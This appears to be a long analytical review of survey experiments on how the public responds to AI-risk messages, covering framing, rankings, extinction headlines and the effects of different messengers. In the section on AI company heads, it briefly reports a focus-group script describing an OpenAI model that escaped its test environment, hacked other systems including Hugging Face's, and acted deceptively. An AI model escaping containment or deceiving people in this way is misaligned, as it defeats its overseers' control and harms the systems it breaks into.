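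The description of global catastrophic risk reduction listed pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts and dangerous technologies. Rethink Priorities thinks that naming these concrete threats may have helped, and that people may care about the near-term benefits of avoiding a catastrophe. Someone who doesn't care about the year 3000 can still want to avoid a nuclear war next year. The name "longtermism" may also put people off, since an "-ism" can sound like an ideology. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" did fairly well even when the name appeared without a description, while "existential security" did relatively poorly.

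Study 3 asked roughly 1,200 British adults to rate several movements and causes, each with a name and a description. The last column of the table gives an estimate of how many people would rate AI safety above the item in that row.

| Item | Average rating (1 to 7) | Would rate AI safety higher |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 6.00 | – |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 | 51% |
| Effective giving | 5.65 | 61% |
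| Longtermism | 4.75 | 78% |

Pandemic preparedness scored about as well as the top two. Effective altruism, which has become a political target, and action on climate change both scored about the same as effective giving. Global catastrophic risk reduction, a broad idea, tied for first place, so specific causes did not consistently beat broad ideas. British respondents seem to have liked the idea of preventing disasters, whether or not the description named a particular one.

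Longtermism's average rating of 4.75 is still above the midpoint of the scale, so people liked it mildly. Each respondent rated every item, and people might judge longtermism less harshly if they heard about it without a popular alternative to compare it with. People liked pandemic preparedness but had relatively little interest in learning more about it, perhaps because they felt that Covid-19 had taught them enough.

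Rethink Priorities also tested whether people could predict these results. It opened six markets on Manifold, a website where users bet on predictions, and the bettors' favoured answer was wrong in four of them. The odds on the favoured answers were between 62% and 72%, so about two misses would be expected if those odds were accurate. In three of the four misses, bettors made the same mistake of expecting British people to prefer effective giving or effective altruism to work on catastrophic risks. Six related questions are too few to prove that forecasters are bad at predicting such results, but they are a reason to test a slogan before trusting anyone's instinct about it.

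### What finishing last in a ranking means

Campaigners focused on AI still have to choose which danger to talk about. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. The lead author works at the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risks.

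The survey used a ranking task called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each respondent saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the strongest and the weakest, judged by how likely they were to make the person act, for example by signing a petition. Each respondent did this fifteen times. In total, respondents answered almost 16,000 of these questions, and each message appeared in about 3,500 of them. In its simplest form, a message's score is the number of times people picked it as strongest minus the number of times they picked it as weakest, divided by the number of times it appeared. Unlike ordinary ratings, this method prevents respondents from rating every message as important.

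Overall, jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk also ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it was fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

A ranking like this only compares messages with each other, so a score of zero doesn't mark the point where a message has no effect. Every question produces one "strongest" and one "weakest" choice, so the scores of all 18 messages add up to zero, and some must be negative even if every message is persuasive. Suppose 10% of people would sign a petition without reading any message. If 30% sign after reading a message about jobs and 20% after reading one about extinction, the extinction message ranks lower but still doubles the number of signatures. If the figures are 8% and 4% instead,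 the ranking is the same, but both messages reduce the number of signatures.

Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that existential risk "is not an effective theme" for engaging the public. Their data support the narrower claim that people think it would move them less than jobs or children would. The researchers suggested psychological reasons for the result, such as reluctance to think about death, but acknowledged having no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms operate for AI. Each theme also had only three messages, so one low-scoring message could pull down the average for the whole theme. A line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real had this effect on the mental health theme.

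This result is compatible with Study 3, where AI safety came top, because the British respondents were comparing causes, while the Americans were comparing reasons to care about one cause. A campaigner could apply both findings by asking for AI safety and starting with jobs. They could still bring up extinction later, since Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a story that worked across ideologies by moving from current problems to future ones.

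### Do extinction stories crowd out present harms?

To find out whether a message persuades anyone, researchers need a comparison group that doesn't read it. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) included such a group in each of the three experiments in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which they preregistered by publishing their predictions before collecting data. They were testing the common complaint that extinction warnings draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation.

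The experiments ran from February to June 2024 with 10,800 participants, most of them American and 1,500 British. Each group saw five news headlines with short introductions about the existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, except for a control group, which saw none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across groups.

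Extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. The effect was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the February experiment and 0.25 in the June one. A message about extinction can therefore change beliefs, at least for a few minutes, even though the theme later came last in the Seismic ranking.

Concern about present harms didn't fall consistently. In February, the extinction headlines raised people's estimate of AI's capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points. The best evidence for distraction came from the May experiment, where readers of extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The correction was warranted because testing 69 hypotheses at the usual 5% level would produce three or four false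 positives even if there were no real effects. The larger June experiment found no such drop.

In the June experiment, people in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. This agrees with the Seismic ranking, but the experiment asked about likelihood only over the next ten years, so people would rate any danger they expect later as less likely.

In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" coming at the expense of present ones. A person can worry about both without worrying less about either, but parliamentary committees have limited hours and funders have limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI, makes this distinction. It treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individual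 minds but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

### How far a text moves people

Longer texts may shift opinion more than headlines do. In May 2024, researchers had Americans read a mock news article of about 400 words on either the risks or the benefits of AI, while a control group read only a one-sentence definition. The article on risks lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points on a seven-point scale, and the article on benefits raised it by 0.24. The article on risks also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, but the article on benefits didn't lower it. In an earlier American experiment, a single sentence warning that AI could end humanity had a much smaller effect. Among people who read it, 55% favoured developing AI, compared with 58% of people who saw no message.

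The article on risks wasn't mainly about extinction. It covered several subjects, including surveillance and schoolchildren who no longer learn to write, so we can't tell which one caused the effect. The researchers also removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to read, so it kept its less attentive members, which could explain part of the difference between the groups.

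In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested material much more explicitly about catastrophe. They asked Americans for their views on AI before and after giving them excerpts from three articles to read. The 97 people in the "Doomsday" group read about severe, large-scale dangers. The results were reported as Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real change with how well they fit no change. The factors favoring a change were about 147,000 to 1 for more negative views of AI's effect on society and 37 to 1 for reduced confidence in safety testing.

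The evidence on whether reading changed people's belief that humans could lose control of AI was inconclusive, even though this is the belief most closely related to extinction. That seems to contradict Hoes and Gilardi, whose headlines raised fears of catastrophe, but the difference in method probably explains much of the gap. Hou and colleagues had only 97 readers and asked different questions about control before and after the reading, which makes a small change hard to detect. Hoes and Gilardi's result is the better guide because they had thousands of participants and compared readers with people who had read nothing. The Doomsday test compared readers only with their own earlier answers, and some may have changed their answers because they guessed what the researchers were looking for.

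The experiment mainly tested whether describing AI as though it were human changes people's views. A group of 718 people read neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems. Some versions said that nobody understands how the models "think", and others that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. The wording made little or no difference to people's views. Repeated exposure over years might have an effect that one session can't reveal, but in the short run campaigners should probably worry more about what a text says than about whether it describes AI in human terms.

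### Arguments and counterarguments

The texts in these experiments were mostly one-sided, but in public debate arguments usually meet counterarguments. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes an informal test in which counterarguments made a large difference. The group surveyed about 570 Americans over four rounds, asking how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered. Each person then read one of eleven arguments and gave a new estimate.

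In the first round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same, although many of those who lowered it said they found the argument fairly compelling. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates went up overall. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 100 to 75 roughly one time in fifteen, so this rise is uncertain. The drop in the first round is harder to attribute to chance, but AI Impacts ran the two versions in separate rounds and didn't assign people to them at random.

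AI Impacts also included a fake argument as a control. It was introduced as a reason to fear AI but said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. As expected, it was among the worst at raising estimates, yet people rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. So ratings of how convincing a message is can be a poor guide to whether it changes anyone's mind. The same doubt applies to the Seismic ranking, which also relies on people's own judgement of what would influence them.

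The argument from expert opinion did worst, even though campaigners use it constantly. A reader of the results pointed out a likely reason. The argument said that experts give extinction a substantial probability, "e.g. 5%", but respondents' own estimates already averaged 24%, so many of them would have learned that experts were less worried than they were. The result may be due more to that number than to the appeal to experts, and a higher figure might have had the opposite effect.

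People also gave much lower estimates when they chose from buttons that included "under 1%" than when they typed a number or used a slider. With a slider, they changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice.

Some studies appear to disagree because they measure change differently. In a small pilot by Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, 79% of people said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks after about three minutes with educational material. In AI Impacts' main round, which compared probability estimates before and after, only 20% moved upwards. The materials were different, and concern isn't the same as probability. But people asked whether a warning they have just read made them more concerned can easily see which answer the researcher hopes for.

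### From opinions to signatures

Campaigners need some people to act as well as agree. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) measured both agreement and action in a preregistered experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. In October and early November 2024, participants read either no speech or a three-paragraph speech by a fictitious politician about the economic effects of automation and AI. The politician promised new jobs and policies to promote the technology in an optimistic version, predicted fewer jobs and promised to protect workers in a pessimistic version, and combined the two in a balanced version.

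Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three petitions, which matched the three speeches. Among those who read no speech, 64% wanted intervention and 45% would sign a petition. The table shows how each speech changed those figures, in percentage points.

| Speech | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
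| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | no significant change |

The pessimistic speech made people want government action but didn't make them more willing to ask for it. It also didn't increase support for redistribution or regulation any more than the other speeches did. These results are in tension with the claim by Trippenbach and colleagues that job messages have the greatest potential to mobilise people. Both findings can be true, because Trippenbach and colleagues had no group that read nothing, so they couldn't tell whether a message that beat 17 others was also better than no message. Their focus groups also gave some reason to doubt that job messages would mobilise people, since participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

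About 43% of participants said they would sign a petition, but only around 3% did so on Change.org, which hosted the petitions. This gap was much larger than the effect of any speech. It arose partly because the link came at the very end of the survey. Those who signed mostly chose the balanced petition (52%) or the pessimistic one (36%). Battiston and colleagues couldn't match signatures to speeches, so the table shows effects on what people said they would do.

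The effects on opinion didn't last. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again a couple of months later, they found no difference between the groups in their demand for intervention. In the meantime, the United States had held a presidential election and the German government had fallen. Zaller's account would predict the same result even without these events, since the effect of one speech soon fades as people hear others.

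Battiston and colleagues describe their result as evidence that "politicizing" AI reduces mobilisation. However, the politician in their experiment had no party and no known record, so the result doesn't show what happens when a real party leader takes up the issue. The speeches tended to weaken people's existing beliefs, and the effects didn't differ significantly by political ideology or country, but a familiar politician might well divide people more.

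### An audience that chose to come

Researchers chose what participants read in all the experiments above, but people choose for themselves whether to attend a public event. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a March 2026 talk at Harvard University about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares co-wrote the book and gave the talk. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed surveys both before and after the talk.

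The audience at Soares's Harvard talk was already much more worried about AI than the general public, so its views are a poor guide to public opinion. Before he spoke, the median attendee put the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment at around 50%. The median in AI Impacts' survey of ordinary Americans was 11% on a similar question. The Harvard attendees were asked to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded, which would raise estimates but is unlikely to account for the whole difference. There was also a gap when the wording was identical. Before the talk, 93% of attendees agreed with the CAIS statement on extinction risk, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The audience didn't represent the university either, since 64 of the 89 attendees had no academic affiliation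 and only four were undergraduates.

Self-selection also affects how much change a survey can find. Because 93% already agreed, few people were left to persuade, and the rise to 96% amounts to two people. Estimates of the risk could change more. The median rose from around 50% to around 70%, but the survey offered broad ranges as answers, so a few people moving to the next range can shift the median by a whole range. The average rose by only 6 points, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer as before.

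Newcomers' estimates changed the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised theirs and two lowered it, though these numbers are too small to mean much. The newcomers had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, so they may have been more open to its argument than other people who know equally little. There was no comparison group, and some attendees may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous.

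Kestin put counterarguments to Soares for about 35 minutes during the talk, and estimates still rose. In AI Impacts' first round, counterarguments had lowered estimates. One plausible reason for the difference is that Soares was there to reply, whereas AI Impacts printed its counterarguments without an answer. To test that, researchers would need to give people the same argument and objection, and randomly assign who also gets the reply.

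## Experiments that change who delivers the message

To measure how much a speaker matters, researchers need three randomly chosen groups. One gets no message, another gets the message without its author's name, and the last gets the same words from a named speaker. If *C*, *A* and *N* stand for average opinion in the control, anonymous and named groups, the total effect splits into two parts:

*N* − *C* = (*A* − *C*) + (*N* − *A*)

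The first bracket is the effect of the words alone, and the second is the further change when people learn who said them. The two can have opposite signs. Suppose an argument raises support for an AI law by 6 points among Republicans, but naming a Democratic senator as its source lowers support by 8. The total effect is −2, and a researcher without a comparison group that saw the argument with no named source would wrongly conclude that the argument had failed.

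### Two presidents and an actor

*Is it the Message or the Messenger?* (Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst, 2023) applied this approach to immigration, in an experiment on 13,099 American Republicans and Democrats around the 2020 presidential election. Barack Obama's 2014 address on immigration and Donald Trump's 2019 address both combined protections for some immigrants with tougher border security, so the researchers could edit each address into one speech in favour of immigrants and one against them.

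Some participants heard the president's own recording. Others heard an actor read the same words, and learned only that some president had given the speech. The control group heard nothing. Everyone then answered 16 questions about immigration, which the researchers averaged into an index from 0 to 1. They used logarithms of ratios instead of simple differences, but the total splits in the same way:

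ln[(1 + *N*)/(1 + *C*)] = ln[(1 + *A*)/(1 + *C*)] + ln[(1 + *N*)/(1 + *A*)]

Adding 1 to each score lets them keep people who scored zero.

The presidents' speeches moved opinion by about 2 to 8% in the direction of the speech, and the effect was significant in seven of eight combinations of speech and party. In nearly all of these, most of the effect came from the words of the speech. Naming the president made a clear difference only when he spoke against his own party's usual position to his own party's supporters. The table shows both cases.

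| Listeners and speech | Total change | Due to the words | Due to the president's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans hearing Trump defend immigrants | 6.9% | about 2.8% | about 4.1% |
| Democrats hearing Obama criticise illegal immigration | 7.6% | about 4.3% | about 3.3% |

Trump's name added nothing detectable when he told Republicans that immigration was out of control, or when he told Democrats that immigrants deserved protection. Afrouzi and colleagues explain this with a result from probability theory. Someone who hears an anonymous speech has some idea who gave it, so their opinion is already an average over the possible speakers. Learning the name then changes their opinion by

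(1 − probability they gave to that speaker) × (opinion if it is that speaker − opinion if it is anyone else)

The first factor measures surprise, and the second measures how much more the listener trusts this speaker than the alternatives. Suppose a listener would be 60% convinced by a speech from Trump and 40% convinced by the same speech from anyone else. If they are already 90% sure that the anonymous speaker is Trump, the speech leaves them 58% convinced, and naming him adds only 2 percentage points. If they think there is a 20% chance that it is him, the speech leaves them 44% convinced, and naming him adds 16 points.

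The results fit this account, since neither surprise nor trust had an effect on its own. People who heard the actor were worst at guessing the president when the speech went against his reputation. The researchers did not measure trust directly, but 78% of Republicans called themselves fans of Trump, compared with 6% of Democrats.

This also means a zero in the last column doesn't prove a leader is unimportant. Listeners who hear an actor read a harsh speech about the border, and know a president gave it, will probably think of Trump. His influence is already part of *A*, so the formula counts it as an effect of the words. The actor's voice and delivery also differed from the presidents', so the comparison involved slightly more than a change of name.

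Two further groups heard Trump or Obama give a light-hearted speech pardoning a Thanksgiving turkey. Their views on immigration didn't change. Merely hearing from a partisan figure therefore didn't push people towards their party's line, at least on a subject where they already knew it.

Naming a leader can also reduce polarisation. When people heard their own leader argue against the party's usual position, the gap between the parties shrank by about 30%, and roughly half of that reduction came from knowing who was speaking. When leaders told followers what they already tended to believe, the gap grew by 11%, and the content of the message accounted for the increase. But a trusted leader could presumably widen the gap in the same way by unexpectedly moving further from the other party.

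The experiment took place within a single survey, so it can't show how long the changes lasted. It also tested only one leader from each party, on a subject where both had firm reputations. Few politicians have a firm reputation on AI, so listeners can seldom guess who gave an anonymous warning. If Afrouzi and colleagues are right, naming the speaker should matter more on such a new subject, provided listeners trust that person.

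### Following Trump in both directions

A politician's name can also change opinions without a speech. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, Barber and Pope (2018) could truthfully tell some people that Trump had taken a liberal position on a policy and others that he had taken a conservative one, because he had made both kinds of statements. They then compared these people's answers with those of people who heard nothing about him.

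Many Republicans followed Trump whether he took a liberal or a conservative position. People who knew little about politics, strong Republicans, those who approved of Trump and self-described conservatives were the most likely to do so. Barber and Pope concluded that group loyalty moves opinion more than ideological principle does. The result for self-described conservatives supports this conclusion, since a person with conservative principles has little reason to follow a liberal cue. The result for people who knew little about politics could equally mean that they used Trump's position as a shortcut.

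People may still resist the messenger when they care about the issue. Barber and Pope (2023), in *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, asked 978 Americans before the 2018 midterm elections how much they cared about each of 20 issues. After the election, they asked the same people for their positions on those issues. Each question was randomly assigned to mention a liberal position of Trump's, a conservative one or neither. Answers scored 1 for supporting the liberal side, −1 for opposing it and 0 for "don't know". The table shows how the cues shifted Republicans' scores. Positive numbers are shifts in the liberal direction.

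| How much the person cares about the issue | Liberal Trump cue | Conservative Trump cue |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | +0.32 | −0.06 |
| Very much | +0.22 | −0.18 |

Cues that went against the party's ideology had about 30% less effect on people who cared about the issue, while cues that agreed with it had more. But even the Republicans who cared most moved by 0.22, equivalent to 11 in every 100 switching from opposing the liberal side to supporting it. The figures for people who didn't care, including the 0.32 for Republicans, are uncertain because participants gave that answer for only 3% of the issues they rated. The margins of error around 0.32 and 0.22 also overlap a good deal.

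AI ranks low among voters' priorities, but that tells us little about whether cues will work unusually well on it. When Barber and Pope replaced each person's own concern about an issue with the public's average concern, the pattern disappeared. A Republican who worries a lot about AI should be harder to move towards a liberal position on it than one who never thinks about it, wherever the subject ranks in the polls.

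These results seem to conflict with those of Afrouzi and colleagues on what happens when a leader takes the expected side. Trump's conservative cues moved Republicans who cared about an issue, but his name added nothing to a speech against illegal immigration. This is probably because Barber and Pope gave people only a policy question and a name, while the immigration experiment first gave them a full speech on a subject where everyone knew Trump's views. In both experiments, Trump moved Republicans more when he departed from the party's usual line. Republicans also had less room to move in a conservative direction, because many already held conservative views.

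Trump is also an unusual politician. Barber and Pope admit they can't tell whether people followed him as a person or as their party's leader, and the two may be impossible to separate for any elected official.

### When the leader looks bought

The formula matters to anyone who recruits a politician to a cause, because trust in the speaker depends on why people think the speaker took that side. In Robison's experiments, described earlier, a party's endorsement raised its supporters' approval of a policy by about 8 points on a 100-point scale. A paragraph suggesting that lobbyists or donors had shaped the party's position cut that increase to about 4 points.

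The exception was the fourth experiment, which Robison ran in September 2020. The endorsement's effect was 12 points without the allegation and 10 points with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Robison suggests that the presidential campaign made people more eager to defend their side. If so, suspicion about a politician's motives weakens endorsements least at the height of a campaign, when such accusations are most common. When all four experiments are combined, the allegation still halved the endorsement's effect.

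The fourth experiment also included a group that read the allegation without learning which party it concerned. Support for the policy fell by 3 points in that group, but the drop was not statistically significant. This makes it less likely that people simply dislike policies backed by lobbyists. In two of the experiments, Robison told another group that the party had consulted experts and the public, which generally made the endorsement more persuasive. An account of how a politician came to hold a view can therefore make their endorsement either more or less persuasive.

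### Arguments survive a leader's disagreement

The best evidence that campaigners can still persuade people whose leader opposes their cause is the experiment by Tappin, Berinsky and Rand, described in the first section. A leader's disagreement changed people's opinions but left the message just as persuasive. In *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?*, Rand describes people as treating the leader's position and the argument as two separate pieces of evidence, which they then combine.

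In a hypothetical example, an argument for testing AI models raises support among Republicans by 4 points, and news that Trump opposes the tests lowers it by 6. Republicans who receive both end up 2 points below where they started. The argument still helped, because support would have fallen by the full 6 points without it. Someone who saw only the net drop would miss this and think that Trump's opposition had made the argument useless.

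Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reanalysed the data and found that the result held under several additional checks. That makes an error in the analysis unlikely, but the reanalysis did not test the result on new people. The original researchers also pointed out that participants learned the leader's position but not the reasons for it. In real politics, sympathetic media would supply those reasons, and people might then discount the opposing argument more.

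A leader's position can easily change opinion more than an argument does, especially if the leader takes an unexpected side, the audience trusts the leader, and people know little about the policy. But these experiments show little sign that it stops people from taking in the argument. In the immigration experiment too, the words produced most of the change in opinion, even though the speeches were emotional and contained almost no evidence.

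### Scientists and journalists on AI

Experiments on who speaks about AI are fewer and mostly test less famous messengers. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans either no text or a short text about AI and the environment. Half of the texts were positive, describing how AI could cut energy use in buildings, and half were negative, comparing AI's electricity use with that of whole countries. They also varied the source of the information, which was either a scientist or scientific study, or a news article.

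Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The control group's average was 8.5. The table shows how far each text moved people from the control group's rating.

| Text | From a scientific source | From a news article |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content had a large effect and the source had almost none, including on support for regulation and subsidies and on intentions to use AI. Of the many outcomes, the source made a significant difference only to people's interest in AI-enabled fridges, which could easily be chance.

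This is good evidence that the label "scientist" adds little to a factual text about AI, but it doesn't show that messengers don't matter. Brodeur and colleagues changed only a few words, such as replacing "a recent scientific study" with "a recent news article", and both versions contained the same precise estimates, which readers would naturally attribute to researchers. None of the sources had a name, a party or a reputation. By the logic of the immigration experiment, readers had little reason to be surprised by either source or to trust one much more than the other. The text was also about electricity, which readers can imagine someone measuring. Nobody can measure the chance of human extinction that way, so readers may rely more on the speaker when that is the subject.

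Scientists who work on AI may also be weaker messengers than scientists in general. Research published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025 found that Americans saw AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists as a whole, though opinions of them were less divided along political lines. The smaller political divide may matter more to a campaigner, because a moderately trusted messenger whom both parties view similarly is unlikely to widen the partisan gap. But the research measured attitudes towards a profession and didn't test whether a warning from an AI scientist persuades anyone.

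### Warnings from the heads of AI companies

Some of the people who have warned most prominently about AI also build it. Engagious tested their warnings in July and August 2026 in focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. In the first round, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, were worried. Liberals found this argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

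For the second round in August, Engagious replaced the three men with an account of a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment, hacked other systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and acted deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard about it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a sizeable persuasive effect. Risks that participants had dismissed as scaremongering in the first round now seemed real.

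This design can't establish that company heads make bad messengers for conservatives, because Engagious changed the speaker and the content together. The first script used famous people's authority to support a prediction, and the second described an event that had already happened. To separate the effects of speaker and content, Engagious would have needed groups that heard Altman describe the incident and groups that heard an anonymous prediction.

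The second script also openly admitted that the risks sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising, which was better received. Focus groups are small, and Engagious published neither the number of participants nor their scores, so we can't tell how large the difference between liberals and conservatives was. We also can't tell which of the three men conservatives found unconvincing. Musk and Amodei have very different political reputations, so testing them together could hide opposite reactions.

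If the difference between liberals and conservatives is real, a lack of trust is one plausible explanation. It is surprising when the head of an AI company first says that its product might kill everyone, but the surprise has no effect on listeners who trust the speaker no more than they trust anyone else. Altman and Amodei had also both signed the CAIS statement on extinction in 2023, and Musk had been warning about AI for even longer, so another warning from them in 2026 was probably not very surprising.

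In the first round, participants supported six specific policies, including an off switch and compulsory incident reporting, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. Conservatives were warier of "more regulation" in general. A messenger who fails to convince people that AI could end humanity may therefore still win their support for a particular safety rule.

### The Pope's words without the Pope

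The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports that, in a January 2026 survey, voters agreed more with statements by Pope Leo XIV and the Republican senator Josh Hawley than with one by Marc Andreessen, an investor in AI. Readers could easily mistake this survey for a much larger test of famous messengers and conclude that Americans trust the Pope on AI more than a technology investor.

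In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, the full account of the survey, Toscano and Stone (2026) explain that they made the quotations anonymous so that respondents' feelings about the speakers wouldn't affect their answers. They also put the quotations in random order.

| Author of the quotation (hidden from respondents) | Main claim | Agree |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | AI's builders must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
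| Josh Hawley | AI works against the working man and enriches an elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman | AI will bring enormous gains through faster science | 38% |
| David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI | The United States must cut red tape and help its companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen | AI may be our best creation, and developing it is a moral duty | 32% |

The survey therefore compares messages rather than messengers. It still shows that more people agreed with Hawley's harsh attack on AI, which uses the language of class conflict, than with any of the three optimistic statements. But some of the quotations make stronger claims than others. Moral discernment is much harder to object to than the claim that AI is the best thing civilisation has ever made. The 28-point gap in agreement between the Pope's statement and Andreessen's might grow or shrink if people saw the names. Catholics might agree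 more with the Pope, and Democrats who liked Hawley's words might like them less if they knew a Republican senator had said them.

Toscano and Stone did randomise a messenger in another part of the survey, but they measured how the message affected support for the messenger, rather than the reverse. They told each respondent that either the Democratic or the Republican candidate in their district held a certain position on AI, and asked whether this made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Trump voters preferred Republican candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children, and Harris voters preferred Democratic candidates who would do so.

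The results for a federal ban on state AI laws were more mixed. Republican voters in the most strongly Republican states punished Republican candidates who supported such a ban, while Republican voters in Democratic states favoured them. So taking a position on AI may change how voters see a politician, as well as how they see AI. Toscano and Stone warn that people are poor at predicting their own votes. Their institute also campaigns against the ban, although they tried to word the questions neutrally.

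### Giving a chatbot a party

An experiment with an AI messenger provides the clearest evidence that a hostile label weakens a messenger. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, asked 2,144 Americans to discuss an economic belief with ChatGPT. Each held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, tried to change the person's mind over three rounds of conversation.

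Before the conversation, one group saw a blank screen and another read a general warning that AI can be biased. A third group read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political side they opposed. The last group read the same warning plus facts linking Altman to the opposing party, and saw a photograph of him beside one of its leaders.

| What participants saw first | Fall in agreement with the belief (0–4 scale) | Loss of persuasion |
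|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 | – |
| Biased against your side | 0.93 | 23% |
| Biased against your side, plus Altman's political ties | 0.86 | 28% |

The general warning made no detectable difference, but telling people that ChatGPT was biased toward the other side made it less persuasive. After that stronger warning, 22% of people abandoned their original belief, compared with 34% of those who saw no warning. ChatGPT still kept more than 70% of its persuasive effect.

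The section on Altman added little to the effect of the lighter warning, and the difference could be due to chance. But it shows how easy it is to link a messenger to a political party, since DiGiuseppe and Robison used only true facts and real photographs. Republicans read that Altman had once compared Trump to Hitler and had donated to Joe Biden's re-election campaign. Democrats read that he had given a million dollars to Trump's inaugural fund. An opponent could use the same approach to try to discredit him as a messenger on AI with either audience.

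People who read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, which suggests that they were defending their side and not just ignoring a source they considered unreliable. The finding that they argued more depends on another AI model's judgement of how argumentative the conversations were. Strong partisans reacted no more than weak ones, which is harder to explain if people were defending their party.

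This experiment seems to conflict with the one by Tappin, Berinsky and Rand, where party leaders' disagreement didn't weaken arguments at all. The likely explanation is that in the earlier experiment Trump or Biden disagreed with an argument somebody else was making, while here the party label applied to the one making the argument. If so, a politician's opposition harms a cause less than having its own spokespeople seen as members of the other party. But the two experiments differed in many other ways, including the subject and the use of a live conversation, and neither was about AI risk.

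### The experiment nobody has published

No large randomised experiment appears to have put well-known names on a warning that AI could cause human extinction. Existing studies each include part of this design. Hoes and Gilardi showed extinction headlines to thousands of people but varied the story, not the speaker. Battiston and colleagues used an invented politician who talked about jobs. Brodeur and colleagues varied the source of an environmental text, and Toscano and Stone used famous speakers but hid their names.

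A good design would start with the three groups in the formula and add several named speakers, such as a Republican politician, a Democratic politician, the head of an AI company and an academic scientist. Everyone outside the control group should read the same words. That is difficult to do without deception, because each speaker must have actually made the statement. Some company heads and academics signed the CAIS statement on extinction, so it would work for them. For politicians, researchers could copy the immigration experiment and pair each person's real statement with an anonymous version.

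Before showing any text, the researchers should ask how much people trust each speaker and whether they already know the speaker's views on AI. They should also ask the anonymous group to guess who wrote the warning, to measure surprise. They could then test the prediction that a name matters most when the audience trusts the speaker and doesn't expect the message. The same prediction explains why campaigners hoped that Trump could promote Covid vaccines or that conservatives could speak for climate policy. On AI, the ideal messenger for Republicans would be a trusted Republican who had previously championed the industry.

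Researchers should measure support for particular policies as well as belief in the danger, since the focus groups suggest that one can change without the other. A second interview some weeks later would show whether any changes lasted. Researchers should also report the results separately for each party.

Cost may be one reason why nobody has done this. Suppose 60% of a party's supporters back a policy after reading the anonymous warning, and naming the speaker changes that share by 4 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 2,350 of that party's supporters in each group. An experiment with a control group, an anonymous group and a group for each of four named speakers would need roughly 28,000 people across both parties, more than twice as many as the immigration experiment. Detecting a change of 8 points would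 take about 7,000 people.

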